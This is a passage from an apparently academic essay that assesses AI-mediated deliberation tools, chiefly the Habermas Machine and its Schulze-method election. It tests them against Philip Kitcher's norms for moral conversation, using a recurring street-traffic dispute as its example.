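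The Schulze method compares candidates two at a time, and a candidate that beats each of the others wins. Sometimes no candidate does, because the results form a cycle. Suppose seven people prefer A to B by 5 to 2 and B to C by 5 to 2, but C to A by 4 to 3. The method then compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the number of winning votes in its narrowest victory. A beats B and B beats C with 5 votes each, so the chain from A to C has a strength of 5. C's direct victory over A has a strength of only 4, so A ranks above C. The same comparison puts A above B, so A wins.

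Tessler and colleagues chose this method because exact copies of a candidate cannot split its vote. This is useful when a language model expresses one idea in several nearly identical ways. An online explainer, *habermas machine*, says they also chose it because it is fairly resistant to strategic voting.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups strongly endorsed. The small reward model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that the researchers prompted but did not train for the task. These models are now several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a current model would predict rankings.

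### What the critiques change

After the first vote, the larger model writes new candidates based on the critiques, the original opinions and the winning draft. The reward model also uses each person's critique to predict their new ranking. The group then votes on four revised drafts.

The explainer describes one session, adapted to compare versions of the system, in which five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The first winning draft acknowledged some benefits of compulsory voting but was mainly against it. It also proposed that the government spend money on raising turnout without coercion, an idea none of the five had mentioned. The critiques led to only minor changes. By the end, four people opposed fining non-voters. The fifth, who had stopped taking part during the critique phase, still disagreed.

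A mediator that can introduce an option nobody had thought of has a clear advantage over a tool that can only sort existing ones. But the session also shows that a group can finish the procedure with a widely endorsed statement and never answer a dissenter's objection.

### What the 2024 study found

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments between January and August 2023 with 5,734 adults living in the United Kingdom, most of them from an online research platform. The results, published in *Science* in 2024, show how people reacted to the system as it was in 2023.

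To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each group as the mediator. In every round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the Habermas Machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. They also endorsed its statements more strongly and rated them higher in quality.

This is a modest advantage over amateurs. None of the mediators was a professional, though the researchers trained them and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The task was also narrower than ordinary mediation, in which mediators normally ask people questions and try out proposals on them. These mediators worked from written opinions, without a critique round. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected people's ratings, but the difference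 in endorsement remained after the researchers allowed for length.

The researchers also asked 155 outsiders to judge the statements. The outsiders rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than the human-written ones. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. So the evidence that the machine writes better than a human is stronger than the evidence that it treats dissenters better.

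The critique round had a larger effect on people's preferences. In three sets of experiments with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised winner to the first winner between 64 and 68 percent of the time. To test whether people valued the later statement more simply because they had worked for it, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. People ranked that version's statements higher, so what they wrote affected the result.

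The study also included a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for such assemblies, selected 200 people to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions, including immigration, Brexit and the prison population. They endorsed the group statements about as strongly as participants in the other experiments did, and they also preferred the revised versions.

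The assembly is good evidence that the approval did not depend on recruiting participants through research platforms. It is weaker evidence that the procedure met Kitcher's norms of inclusion and information. A sample that mirrors the UK population may include no asylum seekers or prisoners, though both groups had a stake in the questions. The organisers also left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually provide, and the system does not check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can therefore lead to an ill-informed statement.

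Members' positions also moved closer together. The researchers measured this as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so a group of five scores 20 points if it splits three to two and 60 if it splits four to one. The average score rose by about eight points, with more movement towards the initial majority than away from it.

### How the majority's favourite can win

Endorsement was high on average, but some members of a particular group may still find its statement unacceptable. Suppose five residents of the street use the system. The shopkeeper and two others want to let cars through, and the father and one other want to keep them out. For simplicity, each draft supports one of three options.

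| Option | Shopkeeper's side (three people) | Father's side (two people) |
|---|---|---|
| A: cars every day | first choice, acceptable | third choice, unacceptable |
| B: cars on weekdays only | second choice, acceptable | second choice, acceptable |
| C: no cars | third choice, unacceptable | first choice, acceptable |

The Schulze method picks A because A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, even though B is the only option everyone finds acceptable.

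Like the counting rules in the earlier two-person example, the Schulze method fails to select B because it uses only rankings. The reward model's scores partly show how strongly each person prefers one statement to another, but the software discards that information when it turns the scores into rankings. In the real election, people also rate how strongly they endorse each draft. Those ratings could show that two members reject A, but they do not affect which draft wins.

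The system may still avoid this outcome because it can write new options. It might draft a statement D that allows cars on weekdays and adds a loading bay around the corner for Saturday deliveries. If the father's side prefers D to A, only one person on the shopkeeper's side has to agree for D to beat A by 3 to 2. D would then win if it also beat B and C.

The critique round could help in a similar way. The father might write that his daughter plays outside at weekends and the traffic then brings on her asthma. If a revised draft includes this reason and one person on the other side is persuaded to rank B above A, B beats both A and C by 3 to 2 and wins.

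Chooi and colleagues found some support for relying on good drafting. They used a language model to simulate people with varied opinions and compared several ways of choosing a statement for them. The Schulze method sometimes picked statements that a sizeable minority ranked very low. When a language model instead wrote a statement intended as common ground, the result was usually much better, though less so if the model was poorly tuned to the population.

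The voting rule does not guarantee any of this, however, because the larger model may never write anything like B or D. Tessler and colleagues included no special mechanism to make the candidates diverse, beyond preventing exact duplicates.

If the model does write B, the simulated election may eliminate it. Suppose every batch of 16 candidates contains a version of A, and the reward model correctly predicts that three of the five residents will rank it first. A version of A then wins every simulated election. All four drafts that reach the residents support cars every day, so the real vote only decides the wording.

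The father's critique also has limited power. He already ranks A last, so even a serious objection cannot lower it further in his ranking. The objection can only lead to a different draft or change someone else's mind. The others never see the critique itself, so they can be persuaded by the asthma only if a draft mentions it.

Chooi and colleagues conclude that the Schulze method is "inherently majoritarian". In the 2024 study, minority opinions did influence the winning statements on average, but an average effect does not protect the minority in any given group. Who is in the minority also matters. If the father were alone against four, two people would have to change their rankings before B could beat A.

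### Rules that would choose differently

Later researchers have redesigned the system more often than they have repeated its experiments with new participants. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), for example, reuses data from the virtual citizens' assembly. Two of the redesigns would pick B in the street example, but each has a drawback.

Chooi and colleagues propose a rule that lets a coalition within a group block a statement if all its members prefer the same alternatives to it. The coalition's share of the group and those alternatives' share of all the options must add up to more than 100 percent. The statements that no coalition can block form the *proportional veto core*.

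In the street example, the father's side makes up 40 percent of the group and prefers two of the three options (67 percent) to A. These add up to 107 percent, so the father's side can block A. The shopkeeper's side can block C in the same way, because it makes up 60 percent of the group and prefers two of the three options to C. B is the only option that nobody can block.

But this result depends on which options are available. If a near-copy of A joined the list, the father's side would prefer only half the options to A, and its total would fall to 90 percent, too little to block A. The shopkeeper's side would now prefer half the options to B, and its total of 110 percent would let it block B. The copy would not affect the Schulze method. Chooi and colleagues therefore weight each statement by how often a chosen language model would write it, and say that people must find the choice of model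 broadly acceptable. Their rule also uses only rankings, so it can guarantee a minority some influence without establishing what its members could live with.

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that the Habermas Machine considers fairness only after writing the text. Their method represents each person by a language model based on that person's opinion. It builds a statement a few letters or a word at a time, searching for the text that is best for whoever likes it least. In tests with these simulated people, the least satisfied person did better than under the Habermas Machine. In the street example, the method should favour B, since B is nobody's last choice.

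Finding the least satisfied person requires comparing how satisfied different people are, and Kitcher doubted that anyone could defend an objective measure for such comparisons. A predecessor of the Habermas Machine was tested with a rule that considered only the most dissenting participant. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues note that such rules assume one person's strength of preference can be weighed against another's, and may reward people who exaggerate. The Schulze method avoids both problems by ignoring strength of preference, so it cannot distinguish a mild preference from a firm objection.

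*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that keeps the Schulze method and is already available as a public website. On the site, AI delegates deliberate in place of particular people by writing opinions, proposing statements and ranking them. Users can correct what their delegates have written, but there is no separate critique round. If the delegates represented the five residents accurately and had the same three options, A would win there too.

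### The Habermas Machine on the five tests

As with Polis and generative social choice, these marks reflect only what the design requires of participants.

| Test | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|
| Accurate grasp | Partly met |
| Adjustment | Not met |
| Wider weighing | Not met |
| Acceptability to all | Partly met |
| Open treatment of remaining disagreement | Not met |

People can learn from the drafts what others in the group want and why, often in more detail than from a Polis statement. But nobody can check a draft against the opinions behind it or ask what a neighbour meant. If a draft reduced the asthma to "concerns about air quality", the shopkeeper could not know what it had left out.

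The critique round gives people a chance to reconsider, which neither of the other two methods does, but they aren't asked to give any weight to what others want. Members can approve or disapprove of the draft or suggest improvements, and the shopkeeper could use both rounds to press for Saturday deliveries. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández makes the related criticism that the design reduces people's part in deliberation to producing and evaluating opinions.

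Wider weighing would require participants to consider how their neighbours react to the conflict and to one another. The larger model receives all the critiques, so it has the information this requires, but the participants see only the resulting drafts. The Schulze method then serves as everyone's scheme of balancing.

The system looks for a statement that the whole group can endorse, and it can draft compromises, so it is better suited to this than a fixed list of options. But it gets only a partial mark for acceptability because a statement can win when two of five people reject it, as the street example shows.

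Polis did better on remaining disagreement because its report shows where the clusters differ, whereas the Habermas Machine returns a single text. Tessler and colleagues point out that this text can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement they have not resolved. But the design does not require the text to mention a disagreement, and it has no step in which the shopkeeper and the father explain to each other how they weigh deliveries against a child's health.

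## Three views of what these tools do to deliberation

Researchers disagree about whether people who use these tools are deliberating. Supporters say the tools bring deliberation within reach of many more people, while critics say they replace it with aggregation. Others want AI to help people engage with one another but let them reach any agreement themselves. Most of the dispute concerns the Habermas Machine, and its critics mostly judge it by Habermas's theory. Kitcher's standard for a conversation is different from Habermas's, so only some of their objections apply under it.

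### Bringing deliberation to more people

In the early 2000s, Americans began to question how their health system allocated donated kidneys. The rule considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life they could expect to gain. Some thought it discriminated against the elderly and overlooked medical urgency. Public consultations with patients, experts and advocates led to a new formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. But the process took 20 years. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues use this case to show what public deliberation can achieve, and ask whether AI could make it faster.

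They describe the obstacle as a trilemma, following the political scientist James Fishkin. A democracy should include as many people as possible, count their voices equally and have them consider the issues thoughtfully. Familiar methods tend to achieve two of these goals at the expense of the third:

| Method | Participation | Equality | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale vote | Yes | Yes | No |
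| Online forum | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Deliberative poll | No | Yes | Yes |

In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of people receive balanced information, discuss the issue in moderated groups and then give their opinions again. This takes too much time and money to work for very large groups.

AI could help more people participate because a language model can read far more opinions than a human mediator. But a single statement for 1,000 people might be bland, and people couldn't easily check it against what they wrote. Tessler and colleagues therefore suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would be split into 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would write a statement for each table. It would then combine these statements in groups of ten, and finally combine the ten resulting statements into one. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage.

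The 2024 experiments used groups of no more than five, so this plan is still speculative. It could also hide a concern that many people share. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents worry about a child's asthma, and one of them sits at each table. The other nine could outvote that person at every table before anyone noticed that 100 people shared the worry.

The argument from equality is stronger. In *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, mattdpearce describes a familiar kind of meeting in which one person uses up the time, another who matters a great deal is absent, half of those present never speak, and the talkers decide. With the Habermas Machine, everyone writes at the same time and every ranking has equal weight, so a hesitant father has as much chance to state his case as a shopkeeper who enjoys public speaking.

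Privacy may also make people more honest. Tessler and colleagues point out that participants need not worry about being judged, since nobody has to know who holds which view. This matters for Kitcher's test of accurate grasp, because the shopkeeper cannot understand a want that the father is too embarrassed to mention. But participants are not fully equal if the reward model predicts some people's rankings better than others'. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that its predictions could be worse for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views.

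For the third goal, they suggest that AI could supply trustworthy information and help people express their opinions before the group meets. But even a tool that achieved all three goals could fail Kitcher's standard, because a resident can think carefully about a traffic plan by herself without giving any weight to what her neighbours want. Low and colleagues identify human attention as a related limit. However quickly AI combines opinions, participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

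Supporters could answer that Kitcher asks for every perspective to be represented, which does not require everyone to read every opinion. A faithful summary could introduce the shopkeeper to perspectives she would never have time to find. This may be the best argument for the tools on Kitcher's terms, provided she uses what she learns.

In an interview that Julia Hermann reported for Justice Everywhere in 2021, Kitcher said that technology could help with the kind of conversations he wants. He thinks global warming calls for conversations that represent every perspective, including those of future generations. When Hermann asked how to set these up, he said that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had made a good start with his Citizens' Convention on Climate. Kitcher wanted similar assemblies all over the world, which would then talk to one another.

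This plan resembles the virtual tables, since small groups meet first and their conclusions are then combined. But Kitcher's groups talk, and he expects their members to open their hearts to one another's needs and feelings. Hermann herself wondered whether virtual conversations can arouse sympathy as well as meeting in person does. Kitcher spoke three years before the Habermas Machine study appeared, so his remark supports technology that helps people converse, but it would be a stretch to read it as support for a mediator that keeps them apart.

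### Replacing deliberation with aggregation

Palomo Hernández makes the most detailed case against the Habermas Machine. He argues that it treats preferences as formed outside deliberation. People write down what they think, and the system looks for the text that will win the most support. They may reflect on their preferences privately, but they never have to justify them to anyone. Following the philosopher John Tasioulas, Palomo Hernández holds that deliberation should give people room to ask what their preferences ought to be.

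This objection applies fully by Kitcher's standard, because it is close to the test of adjustment. If the shopkeeper never asks herself whether her Saturday deliveries matter more than a child's breathing, a draft she likes only suits the preferences she already had.

Part of Palomo Hernández's charge fits an earlier system better. He calls the designers' idea of fairness utilitarian, because the software chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. Tessler and colleagues explain that this was one of the rules they tried in the 2022 predecessor. The Habermas Machine instead combines rankings by the Schulze method. But this does not answer Palomo Hernández's main point, because the Schulze method also takes people's preferences as given.

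The designers' better reply is that participants changed their minds. Groups were less divided after using the system. In surveys after the sessions, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. Palomo Hernández answers that the changes cannot have come from an exchange of arguments, because there was none, and attributes them to the machine's "imposition of a potential agreement".

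That goes too far, because a draft can pass on a neighbour's reasons, and the shopkeeper could find them persuasive. But the designers' evidence does not show that this happened. She might move towards the father's position because she now cares about his daughter, or because the draft suggested that most of the group disagreed with her. Either would change her rating of the issue in the same way, but only caring about his daughter would count as adjustment.

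Palomo Hernández also objects to how little people do. He compares their part to factory work, drawing on the theorist Matteo Pasquinelli's idea that automation copies the division of labour. The design breaks deliberation into tasks, leaves people the simple ones and gives the machine the rest. On Kitcher's terms, the machine does the most important task, which is working out how a shop's deliveries and a child's health could both count. Residents who did this themselves would be practising extended mirroring.

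The designers concede part of this. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) reports a public discussion in which José Luis Martí, of Pompeu Fabra University, asked Tessler whether the system helps people reach agreement through argument or only refines the common ground they already have. Tessler replied that the approach is "minimally deliberative" and loses emotional cues and personal bonds. He hoped that hybrid systems could keep more of what happens when people meet.

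The third objection concerns what the researchers measured. Henrik Skaug Sætra, a philosopher of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that the study measured agreement and endorsement but not respect, trust or empathy. It therefore cannot show whether participants came to understand one another or just accepted the wording. He adds that the friction the system avoids is useful, because disagreements and emotional responses help people see the values behind a position. If the shopkeeper heard the father's voice shake as he described a night in hospital, she might learn something she would not learn from reading a draft.

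Tessler and colleagues accept that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely absent from their system. They think these qualities matter more for resolving a conflict than for agreeing on a document's text, and that researchers have not yet shown whether a good proposal depends on them. They also point out that a policy usually affects many more people than can attend a meeting. If a face-to-face assembly builds warm relations among 100 members, everyone outside it gets neither those relations nor a say.

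This last reply is serious because Kitcher also wants everyone's perspective represented. But he treats inclusion and mutual engagement as separate requirements, so more inclusion cannot make up for a lack of engagement. Sætra's objection is, if anything, stronger on Kitcher's terms than on Habermas's, since Kitcher thinks a good conversation must engage people's feelings as well as their reason.

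### Is agreement the wrong aim?

Some of the critics' objections depend on what Habermas meant by consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, argue that the Habermas Machine's designers misread him. On their interpretation, people who deliberate must be open to reaching agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to impose their own position. But they don't have to reach it, and a discussion that ends in disagreement can still make a decision more legitimate. The machine, by contrast, fails if it doesn't produce a statement the group endorses.

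Kitcher's standard does not depend on whether the designers misread Habermas. Kitcher wants participants to seek an outcome all can accept, so he could not object to the search for agreement itself. But with the Habermas Machine, the software does the searching instead of the participants, and the shopkeeper can spend the whole session pressing for cars to be allowed every day. She would then also lack the openness to agreement that Habermas requires.

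Palomo Hernández argues that the procedure cannot end by finding that people's positions are irreconcilable. This complaint also applies on Kitcher's terms, because his conversation can end that way, although its members must then explain their schemes of balancing.

Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can take several forms. The term comes from linguistics, where it covers anything people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. A statement could therefore record where the group agrees and where it disagrees, and so set the agenda for a later vote or negotiation. They also stress that the system's statements are proposals that people can criticise, revise or reject.

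This is a good answer to Palomo Hernández's further charge that the machine treats its result as the end of debate, but a weaker one to the charge that the design has no place for disagreement, because a statement does not have to mention any disagreement.

In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but has doubts about a machine that generates consensus. He thinks it raises problems about the nature of the agreement, its moral inclusivity and people's practical autonomy. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Zaghouani treats the concern about autonomy as one about representation, arguing that people lose some autonomy when they cannot challenge how a system presents their views.

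This concern applies whether or not consensus is the right aim. If a draft reduces the daughter's asthma to "concerns about air quality", the father can complain in his critique, but he can't make the system correct the draft. The conversation would then fail Kitcher's test of accurate grasp even if everyone endorsed the statement.

A more radical objection is that some conflicts have no solution. Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that values such as liberty and equality can be impossible to reconcile. If so, democracy has to manage conflicts between them openly and protect the losers' chance to try again. Wichers argues that a system optimised for agreement settles a question in advance that democracy should keep open.

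Kitcher can agree with much of what Berlin says, because the shopkeeper and the father could both accept cars on weekdays only and still disagree about commerce and health. Wichers has a stronger case when she objects to hiding the disagreement. If the published statement mentioned only weekday access, the father would find it harder to reopen the question when his daughter's asthma got worse.

### The charge of depoliticisation

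Oleart and Palomo Hernández also object more broadly to what they call technosolutionism, the belief that technology can solve society's problems, which Evgeny Morozov criticised in a 2013 book. They argue that citizens' assemblies already take the politics out of participation, because the assemblies bring people in as individuals and bypass the parties, unions and movements that organise political conflict. AI could make such assemblies cheaper and larger without changing this. Oleart and Palomo Hernández call the Habermas Machine a "deliberation without citizens" and distrust it partly because a large technology company built it.

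They support the argument with observations of two European Citizens' Panels in 2023. At a panel on virtual worlds, the organisers gave people goggles so that they could meet as avatars in a simulated European Commission. Older and less technically confident participants struggled with the equipment, and the session took place almost entirely on an ordinary video call.

At a panel on studying and training abroad, the organisers used an image generator to create portraits of the kinds of people the policy should help, hoping to encourage empathy. Several portraits showed women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panel. This should trouble anyone who accepts Kitcher's standard, because an invented woman cannot tell the panel what she wants or correct its assumptions about her. Its members could sympathise with her and still be wrong about the people she represents.

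Kitcher, however, disagrees with these critics about assemblies in general. The French convention he praised was a citizens' assembly of the kind they distrust. They would prefer what political theorists call an agonistic public sphere, in which organised groups openly contest one another's positions. Kitcher wants an outcome that all these groups could accept, and he cannot adopt the critics' objection without giving up that aim.

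Tessler and colleagues in effect reply on behalf of people whom organised politics overlooks. They note that coalitions do not form around party lines on every issue, and that groups with more resources can give a misleading picture of public opinion. If the street's traders have an association and its tenants do not, a contest between organised groups will include the traders but leave out the tenants. The tenants might do better with a tool that collects each resident's views directly.

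Palomo Hernández makes a narrower objection, that the designers shaped the agenda. In the experiments, a language model generated questions from examples the designers had written, and the designers removed questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. One of their examples asked whether to "further increase" corporate taxes, which could suggest that these had already risen. He grants that groups could use the tool on questions they chose themselves, so his objection applies mainly to the experiments.

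### Helping people engage and leaving the agreement to them

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, also hope that AI can bring deliberation to more people, but they want it to stay in a supporting role. They distinguish AI that finds consensus among positions people have written, which can show people that they agree more than they realised, from AI that generates a consensus statement, which risks doing their deliberating for them.

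Enríquez and colleagues mainly argue that even if a machine produced a statement everybody endorsed, people would miss out on the civic learning that makes an agreement valuable and gives them reason to abide by it. They therefore propose four principles for AI in deliberation. It should preserve people's agency, encourage mutual respect, promote equality and support active citizenship without replacing it. AI may make information easier to obtain, for example by translating or simplifying it, but people should still do the slow work of understanding one another and changing their minds.

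AI could prompt people to reflect, and early trials provide some support for this approach. It could also summarise large numbers of contributions and keep discussions civil. As safeguards, Enríquez and colleagues suggest that people should check AI-generated content, choose among several options instead of receiving one recommendation, and be free to decline the assistance.

They count Polis among the platforms that embody deliberative values and defend its lack of replies. On ordinary social media, replies encourage personal attacks, and people who comment constantly crowd out everyone else. A platform without replies can direct attention to what people say rather than to their status. The street's residents might consider a tenant's statement more fairly if they did not know a tenant had written it. But the shopkeeper would have no way to find out when the father's daughter plays outside,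 and the answer might show that morning deliveries would do her no harm.

The distinction between discovering and generating consensus also matches Kitcher's standard only partly. Suppose a resident submits weekday access as a statement on Polis, and the Habermas Machine drafts the same proposal for another group. Enríquez and colleagues would prefer the Polis version because a person wrote it. Under Kitcher's standard, who wrote the proposal matters less than whether the residents considered one another's wants before accepting it. Polis can find an existing agreement even if no one has done this.

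Who writes the compromise may still matter indirectly. To write one, the shopkeeper has to work out what the father could accept, and if she gets it wrong, he can tell her. If a machine drafts it for her, she loses this reason to understand him. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool meant to teach the skill of finding what others could accept. Users revise a policy proposal and see how predicted support for it changes among people who gave real interviews, along with those people's reasons. This could help users understand what others want, but the interviewees learn nothing about the user, so the engagement is not mutual.

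Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, also wants AI to assist human discussion. He calls most current tools an "engineers' democracy" that offers improved surveys. In the Democratic Commons, a research project he helps direct, language models would translate, summarise, help people formulate their views and facilitate debates. Reber cautions that researchers know much better how to judge a translation than a summary of a political debate.

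He judges a process by whether participants justify their claims, whether positions change and whether people recognise the remaining disagreements as legitimate. These criteria are closer to Kitcher's than an endorsement score is. He also allows a group to deliberate, vote and then deliberate again. If the father's side rejected the winning proposal for the street, the residents could return to the discussion knowing where they differed.

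Zaghouani proposes a compromise in which AI still drafts statements but people have more control over them. Each draft would include at least one minority criticism, identify any unresolved conflict of values, and link every clause to the contributions behind it. Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresented them, and no statement would be final until they ratified it. The father could then have "concerns about air quality" corrected. This would answer the objection about representation and much of the one about hidden disagreement, but the plan has no trial results. The residents would also still be responding mainly to a text rather than to one another.

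Some evidence supports the case for assistance. Tessler and colleagues cite a study of Stanford University's online platform for deliberative polls, where participants rated AI-moderated discussions about as highly as human-moderated ones. The ratings covered, among other things, whether participants had learned a lot about people very different from themselves. Tessler and colleagues take this as a good sign for AI mediation in general. But the platform manages turns in a video discussion among people who can hear one another, so the result supports AI as a facilitator more than AI as a go-between. Enríquez and colleagues say their own evidence shows that such components can work in well-designed settings, not that they already work reliably.

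### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions:

1. Does the engagement have to take place, or is it enough to reach the result that engaged people would have reached? Enríquez and colleagues think people must do the deliberating themselves. Tessler and colleagues are more willing to judge a process by its proposals, though they don't claim that only the outcome counts.
2. Do participants come to understand and care about one another? The designers can point to people who said they had learned about other views. Sætra wants evidence of respect, trust and empathy, which those answers do not provide.
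3. What happens to people who still object? Tessler and colleagues believe that a group statement can record their disagreement. Wichers and Palomo Hernández expect a system that seeks agreement to smooth it over.
4. Does it matter that the mediator is an AI? Supporters value a mediator that can read every opinion and does not judge the people who hold them. Critics worry about who designs it and how participants could challenge it, while Enríquez and colleagues would accept its help but not its conclusions.

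## Whether the engagement must happen or only its result

Suppose a consensus tool recommends weekday access for the street, and the residents would have chosen the same thing if they had talked it over with full mutual engagement. But they never talked, and the shopkeeper still doesn't know that a child nearby has asthma. Kitcher's writings support two verdicts. The tool succeeds on the outcome reading, because it produced the answer that engaged people would have reached, but it fails on the procedural reading, because only the conversation could have justified that answer.

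### The result without the conversation

The reading that only the result is required is clearest in *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, where Kitcher wrote that nobody has to stage the discussions he had imagined. He thought a population-wide attempt would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea", because exchanges among imperfect people are costly and go wrong. He saw the challenge as finding institutions that "generate roughly the right results". Ten years later he added that it is impossible to actually hold such a conversation about the whole research agenda.

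Larroulet Philippi concludes from these passages that well-ordered science is an "ideal-answer". The imagined procedure only helps people work out what to aim at, and they no longer need it once they know the result. He compares it with John Rawls's theory of justice, in which imagined people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. A government that adopts those principles doesn't have to repeat the exercise. By contrast, he calls democracy an "ideal-procedure", because nobody can say who should govern until an election has taken place.

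If the outcome reading is right, the five tests apply to the imagined residents rather than the actual ones. Polis, the Habermas Machine and generative social choice could succeed even if their users ignored one another, and so could an official who made a lucky guess. This reading makes it easier for the tools to succeed, but their supporters would have the difficult task of showing that a tool's results match those of a conversation that never took place.

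### Justification that comes from the inquiry

In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher writes that justification "emerges from the process of moral inquiry". Lane (2023), in *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, reads this as pure proceduralism, the view that a change counts as moral progress solely because of the procedure that produced it. Lane adapts the idea from Rawls, who distinguished procedures that aim at an independently correct result from procedures that make their result correct. A criminal trial aims at an independently correct result, since the court can be wrong about whether the defendant did it. In a fair lottery, only the draw makes a ticket the winner. If moral inquiry resembles the lottery, there is no right answer about cars for a tool to discover.

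But pure proceduralism does not settle whether the residents have to talk. In Lane's summary, an inquiry ends when everyone affected *would* endorse the proposed response under ideal conditions. An answer's correctness could therefore depend entirely on an imaginary conversation, as the 2001 research agenda's does. In his 2021 book, Kitcher denies that anything beyond the conversation makes a moral answer right, but he is less definite about whether anyone must hold the conversation.

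Lane also finds a difficulty in the view itself. Kitcher says the point of moral inquiry is to remedy failures of altruism, and Lane asks why remedying them is morally good and not merely in everyone's interest. If Kitcher appeals to a moral standard outside the conversation, the conversation becomes a means of meeting that standard, and a tool that met it without the conversation might do just as well. Without such a standard, he has explained why people would want these conversations but perhaps not why the results have moral authority. Lane thinks pure proceduralism might still overcome this difficulty and leaves the question open.

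### What Kitcher lets people simulate

In the abstract of *Naturalising Kant*, Kitcher writes that societies and individuals make moral progress when they deliberate "(or simulate deliberations)" in accordance with his three norms. The body of the paper suggests that he means simulation by individuals in their own thinking, though the phrase alone could also cover a computer simulation. He adds that his proposed education in joint deliberation would also refine the sensitivities of individuals who have no representative council to consult and must try to simulate its proceedings. Lane quotes a similar allowance from a footnote in the 2021 book, where Kitcher says that it would be silly to assemble a group for every moral problem, so a person's own deliberations "should try to follow the contours of the conversation" that the group would have.

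In both passages, a person simulates the conversation. If the shopkeeper imagines what the father, the bus driver and the tenant upstairs would say, she has to enter into their perspectives, and she may come to want something different. She does engage with them, though the engagement is one-sided and she could be wrong about all three. If software simulates the conversation instead, nobody on the street has entered into anyone's perspective.

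Lane doubts that even the solitary version would achieve much, arguing that people can hardly ever work out by themselves that they face a moral problem and almost always learn of it because someone tells them. The shopkeeper can't imagine the father's complaint if she doesn't know he has one, and software can't produce it if its records contain no trace of it.

### Which reading suits decisions about values

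The outcome reading is reasonable for the research agenda. The people affected include everyone alive and everyone not yet born, so they cannot all meet. Patients with a neglected disease also benefit from a cure regardless of how the funders came to pay for it. But even in his 2011 book on science, Kitcher seems at times to want an actual procedure for simpler matters. Larroulet Philippi gives the example of setting rules for animal experiments, which is mainly a question about values.

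The procedural reading fits such questions better, mainly because Kitcher thinks morality exists to remedy failures of altruism. A good traffic rule doesn't remedy those failures if the residents who receive it remain indifferent to each other, and they will be just as indifferent when their next dispute begins.

Kitcher is also wary of anyone who speaks for the group. In his history of ethics, moral discussion was democratic until shamans and prophets claimed access to unseen beings and began to dominate it. He counts priests, philosophers and, with some amusement, professional ethicists among their successors. An organiser who announced, on the authority of a program, what the residents would have agreed to would be in a similar position, because the residents could not check the claim without holding the conversation. According to Hermann in Justice Everywhere, Kitcher also insists that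 his method is for real people in the real world and that he is not interested in ideal theory.

The outcome reading still has some merit, because the daughter's lungs benefit from a weekend without traffic whether or not the neighbours care about her. A badly run meeting might also produce a worse rule than a good tool, which is the danger Kitcher warned about in 2001. It would therefore be unreasonable to require everybody to engage with everybody else before any decision counts as justified.

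Kitcher's own work offers a compromise. Irzık and Kurtulmus, in *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*, point out that his 2011 book proposes a version of deliberative polling. A representative group of citizens hears the scientific consensus on an issue, then the challenges to it, then the scientists' replies, and keeps asking questions until its doubts are resolved. Its members then explain to the wider public what they have learned. Irzık and Kurtulmus argue that the group's verdict gives other people a reason to accept the conclusion, since they can assume that the same tutoring would have persuaded them too.

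That assumption is safer for a scientific finding than for a decision about values. Two residents' schemes of balancing may differ, so one cannot simply adopt the other's verdict. But the compromise shows how engagement could be necessary without being universal. Some people would have to engage with one another, and they would have to be varied enough for everyone else to recognise their own concerns in the discussion. A tool that lets nobody engage would fail even this weaker demand.

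### Can anyone know what the conversation would conclude?

Larroulet Philippi mainly argues that the outcome reading sets a standard nobody can use. He again compares Kitcher with Rawls, who made his imagined choice as simple as he could. Rawls's choosers know nothing about their own circumstances, care about the same short list of goods and pick from a few candidate principles, yet philosophers still disagree about what they would pick. Kitcher's participants bring every perspective in the human population and must produce a complete list of research projects with a level of support for each.

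Kitcher makes one prediction, that the participants would endorse a fair-share principle for medical research. On this principle, each disease receives attention in proportion to the suffering it causes, leaving aside how easy it is to treat. Larroulet Philippi replies that they could just as well favour the worst-off patients, spend equal effort on each disease, or aim for equal results. Nothing in the description of the conversation excludes these alternatives. Larroulet Philippi also doesn't think small panels of real citizens could reveal the answer, since real people cannot understand every line of research or commit themselves to promoting everyone else's wishes.

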